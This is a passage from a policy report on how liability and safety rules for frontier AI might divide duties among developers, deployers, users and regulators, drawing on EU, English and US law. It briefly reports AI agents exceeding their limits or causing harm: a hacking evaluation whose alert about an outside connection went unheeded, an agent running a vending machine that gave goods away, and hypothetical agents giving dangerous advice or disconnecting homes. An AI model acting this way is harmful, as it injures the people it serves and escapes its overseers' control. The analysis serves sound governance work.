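A developer cannot recall copied weights the way a food company recalls a bad ingredient. Kierans and colleagues argue that nobody can simply patch a dangerous ability out of a model without fully retraining it. That is too pessimistic for a hosted model, which the developer can filter or withdraw the same day. A regulator would also struggle to find copied weights. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* favours a version of the nuclear industry's peer inspections for AI, but acknowledges that weights are easier to hide than nuclear facilities.

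A legal duty to disclose would help knowledge pass along the chain, but only knowledge of faults that somebody has already discovered.

Checking developers also takes staff and money. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority had about 1,270 staff and spent about £140m in 2022, while the country's nuclear regulator had about 670 staff and spent £90m. The government had committed £100m over 18 months to its Frontier AI Taskforce, or about £67m a year. The gap in funding was therefore modest, but the taskforce had no legal power to inspect a developer.

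Aviation became safe largely because investigators learned from crashes that each killed at most a few hundred people. Most AI incidents so far have also been small enough to learn from. But Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which is not possible after a catastrophe. Learning from accidents also fails if the worst one comes first, so for extreme risks developers and regulators have to learn from near misses, and those need to be reported to them.

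The argument that AI differs too much from food, aviation and finance is therefore strong against rules that rely on a complete list of hazards or a precise measure of safety, but much weaker against rules that need only an identifiable firm with the power to act. Even aviation is having to adapt its rules. The World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026) points out that aviation rules have long assumed that people make the important decisions and machines help carry them out, which may not be true of pilotless air taxis.

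### Safety after the factory gate

Some people who work in cybersecurity argue that developers cannot finish the work of AI safety before they release a model. They draw on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who, like Reed and colleagues, traces many failures to interactions that appear only once a system is in use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot see a bank's customers or a hospital's routines, so the bank and the hospital need their own staff who can spot and control the danger.

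The argument also draws on Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, who observed in 1997 that organisations under pressure to save money and effort drift towards unsafe practices, often without anyone deciding to. The clerk at the electricity supplier might begin by checking every disconnection, then half, and eventually only those the software flags. Someone at the supplier could notice this drift, but the developer could not.

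This is convincing for ordinary harms, and airlines and banks similarly employ their own safety and risk staff. But it does not work for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If 1,000 deployers each independently had a 99% chance of stopping a determined attacker, an attacker who tried all of them would almost certainly get past at least one. A safeguard that the developer builds into a hosted model protects every service that uses it. Deployers also can't prevent harm that happens before they receive the model.

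### Five rules to borrow

The five strongest candidates for borrowing would demand different things from each party:

| Rule | Developer | Deployer | User | Regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard analysis by step | Plan controls for training, internal tests and release | Plan controls for tools, permissions and monitoring | Follow the plan's limits and report failures | Inspect plans and records |
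| Certification before release | Prove that the model meets set limits | Use certified models within their approved conditions | Stay within those conditions | Set the limits and examine the evidence |
| Validation by the deployer | Share test results, known faults and notice of updates | Test the system on its own tasks, before and after launch | Supply realistic cases and report errors | Check that the testing is competent and independent |
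| Named executives | Name someone who can stop a test or release | Name someone who can suspend the service | Large firms name someone to oversee use | Decide whether that person took reasonable steps |
| Shifting losses | Pay for harm it was best placed to prevent | Pay for harm from missing checks or excessive permissions | Pay for deliberate misuse or gross carelessness | Define the duties and keep them up to date |

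### Hazard analysis by step

HACCP, the food industry's method, suits frontier AI better than its reliance on known microbes suggests. A firm can usefully ask what could go wrong at each step even if it can't list every hazard. For an internal cybersecurity test, one hazard is that the model reaches the internet. The control is an isolated network, the limit is zero outside connections, and an automatic monitor checks for them. If the monitor detects a connection, staff must stop the test until they can explain that connection. Under such a plan, OpenAI's on-call staff would probably have had to stop the evaluation on 27 June instead of deciding whether the alert was serious.

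The method works less well for hazards such as deception, which no instrument measures reliably. Some evidence supports related methods. Kierans and colleagues cite Rismani and colleagues (2023), who found that hazard analysis from aviation and medical devices also reveals dangers in machine learning, but needs continuous monitoring after release. A report on the website of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation recommends considering the whole system before focusing on its AI component. The electricity supplier should therefore examine its untidy records as well as the model.

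A plan can also become a formality, like the checklist audit at Jensen Farms. Even so, developers and deployers could adopt the method now, with much shorter plans for low-risk services.

### Certification before release

Certifying a whole frontier model as safe is the least suitable of the five rules at present. It requires a good way to measure safety and a design that stays the same long enough to examine. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* says AI has no "common measuring stick" and would give government agencies six months to publish one. That seems optimistic, given how quickly the tests stop being useful.

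Speed is another obstacle to certifying AI models the way regulators certify aircraft. American certification of a new aircraft type has up to eight phases (Sovero, *Aircraft Certification*, 2026) and usually takes years. If approving a model took nine months and developers replaced their models every six months, each model would be out of date before it was approved. Regulators could examine only what had changed, but when they did this for the 737 MAX, they missed the combined effect of many changes. Further training can also alter a model's behaviour in unexpected areas.

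A more flexible option is a safety case, in which the company argues from evidence that its system is safe enough for a particular purpose. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), nuclear power and aviation already use them, but it was still unclear what they would look like for frontier AI. A weak safety case might also reassure deployers more than it should, as the Peanut Corporation of America's certificates reassured its customers.

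Drug regulation is a better model than a single check before sale. An American company that wants to test a new drug on people must first apply to the FDA and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. A similar rule for AI could apply before a developer runs its most capable new models with weakened safeguards, or lets them do important internal work. The regulator would examine a few severe dangers and the controls against them, but would not have to certify that the model was safe in general. It would need enough expert staff to respond within 30 days, and the developer would have to accept some delay.

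### Validation by the deployer

Banks check the models they buy, and this practice suits most ordinary uses of AI because a deployer can test a model on its own task without seeing the weights. The deployer in the electricity case could run the agent on a random sample of 3,000 past orders. If the agent made no mistakes, the deployer could be 95% confident that its error rate on similar orders was below 0.1%. At 100,000 orders a year, that could still mean up to 100 wrongful disconnections annually, so the deployer would need either a much larger test or a human check on doubtful addresses. The electricity supplier would have to provide the past orders and report any mistakes.

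Validation won't reliably reveal a rare but catastrophic behaviour, and a developer's update can immediately make the results out of date. Deployers therefore need advance notice of changes and, where possible, time to keep using the old version. Many small deployers lack the skill to run good tests, so an industry body could run them for firms with similar uses. Deployers also need to keep testing after launch. Smakman and Davies found that other sectors have not always monitored products well after release, but more resources can help.

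A deployer that finds a problem must also be able to switch the model off. When bad data disrupted American radar and radio links in autumn 2026, the FAA stopped takeoffs, and more than 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely over four hours, according to *Look to the Skies*. Air traffic controllers had procedures for working without their normal systems. An electricity supplier that has dismissed all its clerks may have no way to do their work without the model.

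### Named executives

Britain's rule that named executives must answer for particular areas of a bank is the easiest to apply to frontier AI, because it doesn't require a complete list of hazards or a reliable measure of safety. The developer only has to name someone responsible for internal testing, for example, and give that person the authority to stop it.

AI Frontiers proposes a similar arrangement, in which an AI company assigns each type of risk to one person and these risk owners meet regularly as a committee. Meeting could help them notice dangers that cross several areas, but each member may also assume that someone else will act. One person should therefore have clear power to stop a test without the committee's agreement. In OpenAI's case, a regulator could then ask that person what instructions the on-call staff had received and why the warning in May had not led to stricter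 ones.

It is hard to say which steps were reasonable when the whole industry is still learning, and there is little evidence from banking that the rule prevents harm. But it costs relatively little, so it is worth applying to frontier developers and large deployers. Small users could simply tell the deployer whom to contact when something goes wrong.

### Shifting losses

Loss-shifting suits AI when the law can identify the party able to prevent the harm and that party can pay. Card networks identified that party by checking who had failed to adopt chips. AI has few tests this simple, because useful precautions change quickly. A list of duties like Singapore's would soon be out of date. A fixed split of losses like Britain's rewards new precautions, but each party gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

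A combination of these rules might work for hosted models. If an agent causes a $10,000 loss, the developer and the deployer could each pay $5,000 by default. A developer that had concealed a fault would pay the full $10,000, as would a deployer that had ignored a warning about one. The victim could claim the whole amount from the deployer, which would then recover the developer's share, so the victim would not have to find out which company had made the mistake. The default split would need to vary by service, since half is too much for a developer with little influence over how a deployer uses its model.

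Responsibility is harder to assign when weights are copied, because the person who misuses them may be impossible to find. The law can still make the developer pay for carelessly releasing the weights or failing to protect them from theft. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. But even the richest developer could not pay for a large enough harm, so the threat of liability would be a weak substitute for controls before release.

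## How AI law divides duties among developers, deployers and users

A legal duty achieves little unless the party that holds it has the knowledge and power to meet it. Even a deployer that tests a model on its own task needs to know which faults the developer has already found. The EU's AI Act requires developers to share some of this knowledge, while English and American law mostly leave disclosure to contracts and lawsuits.

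### Developers under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models. A developer must document how it trained and tested its model, for regulators to examine on request. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Other duties concern copyright and a public summary of the training data, and Article 54 requires most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must test such a model, partly by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

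These duties belong with the developer, because only the developer has the test results and controls the original weights. But regulators are entitled to more information than deployers are. For systemic-risk models, the Act's minimum list of documents for regulators includes evaluation results. Its list for firms that build on a model includes items such as the model's intended tasks, licence and input formats, but not known faults. A deployer could argue that the word "limitations" in the Act covers serious faults, but the developer could reply that the Act lets it protect trade secrets. The deployer in the electricity case might therefore receive every listed document and find nothing about similar addresses.

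Some of the knowledge needed to prevent harm doesn't exist when the developer writes its documents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its Claude model run a vending machine in the company's office. The first trial lost money. An improved version did much better in the office, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. An honest report on the second office trial would have misled the newspaper about how the system would perform there. The paper argues that agents widen existing knowledge gaps between firms, and that disclosure by suppliers is not an adequate answer.

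### Firms that change or use a system

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for finished systems apply only to "high-risk" ones, such as those that rank job applicants or assess credit. Under Article 25, a firm takes over the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. For example, an employer that adapts a general writing assistant to rank applicants must itself assess the risks and test and document the system. This is reasonable because the employer may be the only party that knew about the new purpose.

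However, the employer may know little about how the assistant works. The original supplier must give it the necessary information and technical access, unless the supplier has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can easily add that prohibition to its terms, which would leave the employer with all the duties but without much of the supplier's knowledge.

The threshold for becoming the developer of a modified model is much higher. Guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025 suggest that a firm crosses it when its retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. But computing power is a poor guide to danger. Gade and colleagues undid Llama 2's safety training for less than $200, far less than a third of what Meta spent to train the model.

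Article 26 covers organisations that use high-risk systems, which the Act calls "deployers" and this report calls users. They must follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities. A hospital, for example, can meet these duties fairly well because it may be the first to notice that a tool misses tumours on images from its own scanner, and it can switch the tool off, though it cannot repair the model.

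| Duty | Who holds it | Relevant knowledge | Power to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain the model's limitations (Article 53) | Developer | Good for faults it has found, poor for new uses | Full |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Developer of the largest models | Better than anyone else's, but incomplete | Strong until others hold copies |
| Meet the high-risk rules after a change (Article 25) | Whoever made the change | Good on the new purpose, often poor on the original system | Strong over its own changes |
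| Oversee and monitor (Article 26) | User | Good on its own setting, poor on the model | Can stop the system but not repair it |

The EU AI Act's duties for model developers have applied since August 2025. Its high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, a company that notices a fault in a hiring tool it uses has no duty under Article 26 to report it.

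The delay probably doesn't affect the electricity supplier. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but software that chases unpaid bills is unlikely to count as one. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is meant to compensate injured people, which the AI Act's fines do not do. EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Like the 1985 directive it replaces, it imposes strict liability, but it expressly covers software, including AI systems, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape*. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

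The directive makes the manufacturer of a finished product liable for its defects. The manufacturer of a defective component, such as a model inside an agent, is also liable, and the injured person can recover the whole loss from either. Micallef Grimaud (2026) warns in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that a firm can accidentally become a manufacturer by putting its own brand on another company's AI or substantially modifying it without authorisation.

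A developer can also be liable, for as long as it controls its software, for a defect that an update introduces or for failing to supply a necessary security patch. This rule suits hosted models better than the American rule for component suppliers like DuPont. Free open-source software supplied outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for that product.

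The directive deals with knowledge asymmetry in three steps:

1. The claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
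3. If the technology is so complex that proof is still excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The defendant can try to rebut each presumption. As with airlines under the Montreal Convention, much of the burden of proof therefore falls on the party that has the records. Countries may differ in how readily they shift that burden. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the third step, which helps claimants, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

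The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that people do not use exclusively for work. In an EU country that had adopted it, the tenant could probably claim compensation for her spoiled insulin from both the deployer and the developer without proving carelessness. But the directive does not cover purely financial losses, and companies can't claim under it. It would not have helped Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to an expensive sponsorship, or Hugging Face.

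About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland found that only Hungary and Croatia had finished putting the directive into national law. Another 12 countries had started, and the remaining 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a company, but she can ask the court to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible, or sue the government over the delay.

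The new rules will also take time to reach every system because they apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A later update or substantial modification may bring an older product under the rules, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Developers update hosted models often, so most of these could be covered fairly soon.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

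In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. For example, a woman who lost a job offer because of a discriminatory hiring tool could have used it to claim for that loss, which the Product Liability Directive does not cover.

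The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. According to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the withdrawal was part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

The European Parliament argued about the decision again in October 2026. Socialist and Green members want a new liability law, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. That is a reasonable objection to more duties before harm occurs, but it doesn't address compensation afterwards. A better objection is that national laws already allow claims based on fault. The missing part is help with evidence, which matters most when one company holds all the records. Incidents with AI agents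 have made harm during testing a central part of the debate, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

### English law and misuse by third parties

Lavy and colleagues, who drafted the July 2026 statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, think English law can deal with most AI harms without a new system of liability. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), they compare a developer whose AI is misused to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer presumably knows that some people will misuse its knives, but it is not generally liable for a stabbing because the criminal made an independent decision. An AI developer or deployer is similarly unlikely to be liable for misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. Liability for a more general-purpose AI would require more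 extreme circumstances.

This analogy suits a model that users have copied better than one the developer hosts. A knife manufacturer can't see how customers use its knives or take them back, but a developer that hosts its model can often monitor use and cut off access, so the exception for preventable misuse could cover many cases. It is also unclear why a model's general purpose should protect its developer so strongly. A general purpose makes a particular misuse harder to foresee, but once monitoring has flagged a fraudster, the developer can suspend the account regardless of the model's other uses.

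American courts may reach a similar result. The Institute for Law & AI warns that courts may treat a malicious act as breaking the causal chain, which would leave victims to sue attackers who have little money. It recommends strict liability for developers and some deployers when their systems contribute to attacks on critical infrastructure or to harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

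One of the drafters' suggestions could discourage companies from addressing risks. According to a summary on Mondaq, they think a company is more likely to owe a duty of care if it has previously sent updates to deal with risks. A company that never sent any might then be less likely to be held liable. The EU directive avoids this problem because a manufacturer can be liable for failing to send updates.

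The final statement also suggests an answer to the problem of many hands. Suppose four suppliers' careless errors each delay a hospital alarm by ten seconds, and any delay over 25 seconds harms the patient. No single error would have caused harm, and removing any one would still have left a 30-second delay, so each supplier can say that its error made no difference. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the drafters see no reason in principle why a claimant harmed by AI could not rely on a more generous rule for such cases, under which she may only have to prove that each party's carelessness materially contributed to the harm.

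### California and Congress

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. The law does not create strict liability, according to Mondaq. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence from Air Canada, which had argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for giving wrong information about bereavement fares.

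The ban applies even to a small business that used the system and could not inspect the model. But that business can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. This argument will usually be weaker for the developer, which could have tested for the fault, so the same rule may affect the two quite differently.

The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go much further. According to Mondaq, it would treat AI systems as products and allow claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system without authorisation or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was solvent and within the court's jurisdiction.

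This would protect a deployer that didn't know about the fault, but it could be too lenient on a careless one. Suppose the developer's terms allowed an agent to disconnect homes without approval, and the deployer chose that setting without testing it. The deployer would have neither modified nor misused the system, but it could easily have required a clerk's approval.

A newer bill matches liability more closely to knowledge and power. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage by hacking (MeriTalk's *Hawley,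 Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The bill would be relevant to a developer that, like OpenAI, was deliberately testing hacking skills.

Other legislators want to limit developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. In return, developers would have to publish documentation that includes the known ways a model fails, and they would lose the protection if they were reckless. Professionals can often use such information well, but as Selbst pointed out, a doctor can't tell from an error rate which scans a tool has misread.

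Congress has passed none of these bills. Any that it doesn't pass before its current term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws, but it has not done so for AI. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Since then, President Trump has ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement that laws like Colorado's are pre-empted where they conflict with federal regulation. Neither is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, so AB 316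 still applies.

The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would stop states from imposing new duties on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law and rules for deployers and users. An injured person could still sue for negligence, but states would have less power to make the largest developers publish the information that deployers need.

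The industry's best argument for federal preemption of state AI laws is that fifty different sets of definitions would burden small firms most. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, made this point at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a provision that would restrict states for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". A national standard is easier to defend if it requires developers to disclose what they know. Overriding state duties without replacing them would relieve developers, the best-informed party, of those duties.

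The bill may soon change. Lori Trahan, its Democratic sponsor, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump, who has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, would normally take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

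### How contracts move losses downstream

Whatever duties the law imposes, companies can often use contracts to decide who bears the cost. The Mondaq summary of the UK statement describes deployers as a "squeezed middle" because they may be liable to their customers but unable to recover the money from the developer.

Suppose a deployer pays a developer $60,000 a year, and their contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, a common limit for software. A fault in the model then costs the deployer's customers $1m. If the deployer has to compensate them in full, it recovers $60,000 from the developer and loses $940,000. If its contracts with customers set the same limit, they lose the $940,000 instead. In either case the developer pays only $60,000, so this contract gives it no reason to make a $500,000 repair that would prevent the whole loss.

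A limit on the developer's liability can be reasonable if the deployer understands the risk and accepts it for a lower price, since the developer can't control every use of its model. But a deployer that doesn't know about a fault can't ask for a discount, and its customers usually know even less. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. The bank can test how often the agent makes mistakes, but customers can hardly judge this.

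The law restricts such terms mainly to protect people who have suffered physical harm. The EU directive prevents companies from using a contract to exclude their liability to an injured person. English law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Terms that divide losses between companies are usually valid, though Colorado's rule on discrimination claims is an exception. Legislators could go further by voiding any limit on a supplier's liability for a fault it knew about and concealed. Companies could still allocate unknown risks as they liked, and developers would have a reason to disclose known ones.

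### One known fault under three laws

Suppose a chain of hardware shops offers customers a free app whose agent gives advice on home repairs. The chain is the deployer, and it built the agent on a general-purpose model from another company, the developer. The developer had found in testing that the model confuses two products in about one in 2,000 conversations about household chemicals, but told nobody. A customer asks how to clean a stained bath, and the agent tells her to mix bleach with an acidic limescale remover. The mixture releases chlorine gas, which damages her lungs and causes a loss of €200,000.

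The deployer had tested 500 such conversations and found no mistakes. At an error rate of one in 2,000, a test of that size has a 78% chance of missing the fault. If the developer had disclosed the fault, the deployer could have added a fixed warning never to mix cleaning products, at almost no cost.

In an EU country that has adopted the new directive, the customer could sue both companies without proving that either was careless. The court could order the developer to hand over its test results. Neither company could argue that the defect was scientifically impossible to discover, because the developer had discovered it. The deployer could not defend itself by saying that it didn't know about the defect.

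The customer's main difficulty would be that she was hurt by advice. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), a reader was injured after following a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from what counts as a product. The customer would reply that the defect is in the software that generated the advice, and that software is now a product. Her argument seems stronger, but a court might not accept it.

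Under English law, strict liability would probably not apply because the app is pure software, so she would have to prove negligence. The deployer had presented the agent as speaking for the company but had also tested it. She could still argue that any shop selling bleach should have thought of the fixed warning. Her claim against the developer would have to overcome the drafters' doubts about liability for general-purpose models. They accept that the developer of a specialised medical tool may owe a duty of care if it knew that errors were likely, hard to detect and harmful. All three seem true here, so a court might extend that reasoning to this developer.

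In California, AB 316 would prevent both companies from blaming the agent's autonomy. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an opinion article, argues that a developer that took all the standard precautions is unlikely to be liable under American negligence law, even if its engineers knew the precautions might fail. Those precautions are less likely to protect a developer that concealed a specific fault. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier of hazardous material may rely on its buyer to warn others only if the supplier warned the buyer or knew the buyer was already aware of the danger, and could reasonably expect the buyer to pass on the warning. A court might also apply strict product liability. According to Lawfare, some courts have applied it to the design of social media platforms.

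| | EU directive, once in national law | English law | California law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must she prove carelessness? | No | Yes | Not if the court treats the software as a product |
| Could she obtain the test results? | Yes, once her claim is plausible | Usually, after starting a claim | Usually, after starting a claim |
| Is the deployer liable? | Probably | Only if it should have done more | For negligence, only if it should have done more |
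| Is the developer liable? | Probably | Possibly | Probably |

The EU directive gives the customer the best chance of compensation, but it doesn't ensure that the right company pays in the end. She might well sue only the shops, which she knows and can find. If their contract limits the developer's liability to €60,000, the shops would bear the other €140,000 for a fault that only the developer knew about.

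## When liability is not enough: regulators, auditors and insurers

The customer who breathed chlorine gas would at least know which app had advised her, and the hardware shops could probably pay. Other people harmed by frontier AI may never learn which system was involved, or may win a judgment against a company that cannot pay. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares lawsuits after the harm with safety rules made in advance. It gives four considerations for choosing between them: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

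### The four considerations applied to frontier AI

Developers know far more about their models than officials do. This favours liability over regulation, because developers can choose their own precautions and pay damages if they choose badly. A regulator that can't tell safe firms from dangerous ones has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

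A regulator sometimes knows things that developers don't. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to make biological weapons, and an agency that collects incident reports from every developer can see patterns that no single company would notice. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that when firms underestimate a risk because they lack such information, rules can correct the mistake.

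Two considerations favour rules made in advance. A frontier model could do more damage than its developer is worth, and the victims may be unable to trace the damage to the model. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never find out that AI played a part. If a million people each lose $20, none of them has much reason to hire a lawyer even if they find out.

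Administrative costs are harder to judge. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar victims receive. But those costs arise only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator needs staff every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* concludes that lawsuits may therefore be the cheaper way to control very rare events.

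That conclusion applies more to the many businesses that deploy AI than to the few that develop frontier models. A regulator that spent £70m a year supervising ten developers would be worth its cost if it reduced the yearly chance of a £100bn disaster by 0.07 percentage points. Inspecting every firm that uses a chatbot would cost much more and prevent smaller harms.

### Why a $1bn company spends too little on a $100bn harm

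Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it can't pay in full what a court orders. In Shavell's model, a firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, *q* is the chance that someone sues after an accident, *h* is the harm, and *y* is the value of the firm's assets. The firm can't lose more than it has, so it counts only the smaller of the harm and its assets. Society would prefer the firm to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*.

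For example, suppose a developer worth $1bn has a model that could do $100bn of harm, and the probability of an accident is 0.4 divided by the developer's safety spending in millions of dollars. Spending $20m then leaves a 2% chance of an accident, and spending $200m leaves a 0.2% chance.

| The developer's position | What it spends on safety | Chance of an accident | Expected total cost to society |
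| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can pay $100bn and is certain to be sued | $200m | 0.2% | $0.4bn |
| Worth $10bn and certain to be sued | $63m | 0.6% | $0.7bn |
| Worth $1bn and certain to be sued | $20m | 2% | $2.0bn |
| Worth $1bn, with a one in four chance of being sued | $10m | 4% | $4.0bn |

Once the $1bn developer has spent $20m, another $1m would save society about $95m in expected harm. It would save the developer slightly less than $1m, so the developer stops at $20m.

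Raising the damages wouldn't help. If victims sue in only one case in four, a court could in theory restore the incentive by awarding four times the harm, but a company that is already bankrupt has nothing more to lose. Strict liability wouldn't help either, because the developer already expects to lose everything in any accident that leads to a lawsuit.

A rule requiring $200m of precautions would solve the problem if the regulator knew this was the right amount, but it probably wouldn't know. Suppose half of all developers could each do $1bn of harm and the other half $49bn, and the regulator can't tell which are which. By the same formula, developers in the first group should each spend $20m and those in the second $140m. A regulator that knows only the average harm, $25bn, would make everyone spend $100m.

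Shavell found that combining liability with regulation is usually best. If the more dangerous developers are worth $36bn, fear of liability leads them to spend $120m on safety even without the $100m standard, so the regulator can relax it and let safer developers spend less. If the more dangerous developers are worth only $9bn, liability alone would lead them to spend just $60m, so the regulator has to keep the standard. Liability then gives them no extra incentive to take care, though it may still provide victims with some compensation.

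### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies, whose companion chatbot featured in Megan Garcia's lawsuit, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (Character Technologies, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Investors had valued it at $1bn in 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026). In December 2026 the company announced plans to sell its app and business for $24.7m in cash and license technology to Disney for $20m (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Both deals needed a judge's approval, and state attorneys general who opposed them asked to delay the sale hearing by a week (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026).

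Harm to children was only one of the company's problems. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company blamed its bankruptcy on legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent, and that it was losing $8m to $9m a month. The $44.7m from the two sales would cover about five months of those losses. The company put both its assets and its liabilities at between $50m and $100m (Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*). It had reached preliminary settlements with five families, but other suits and several government investigations were still open. The case shows that people with claims may have to share what is left with every other creditor. It doesn't prove that the company's liability for harm exceeded its assets, because no court had decided what it owed.

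The case also shows how quickly an AI company's assets can disappear. Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that Disney had hired 66 of the company's 86 employees and expected to pay them $180m over three years, nine times the price of the licence. Creditors can sell a bankrupt factory's machines, but they can't sell an AI company's engineers or collect the salaries a new employer pays them. A developer's valuation in a good year is therefore a poor guide for legislators or insurers judging whether it could pay for an accident.

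The company asked to sell its assets free of all claims, so a buyer would not inherit the families' lawsuits. But the judge declined to approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, leaving that question for later. Families who sued earlier had another defendant, Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. Google joined the settlements that the company agreed to early in 2026.

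One remedy is to require firms to hold a minimum level of assets before they may take the risk. This is attractive because, as Shavell (2005) explains, firms with too little to lose take too little care and do too much of the risky activity. But such a requirement would also exclude small companies that are careful, while admitting large ones even if they are careless.

### What regulators can find out

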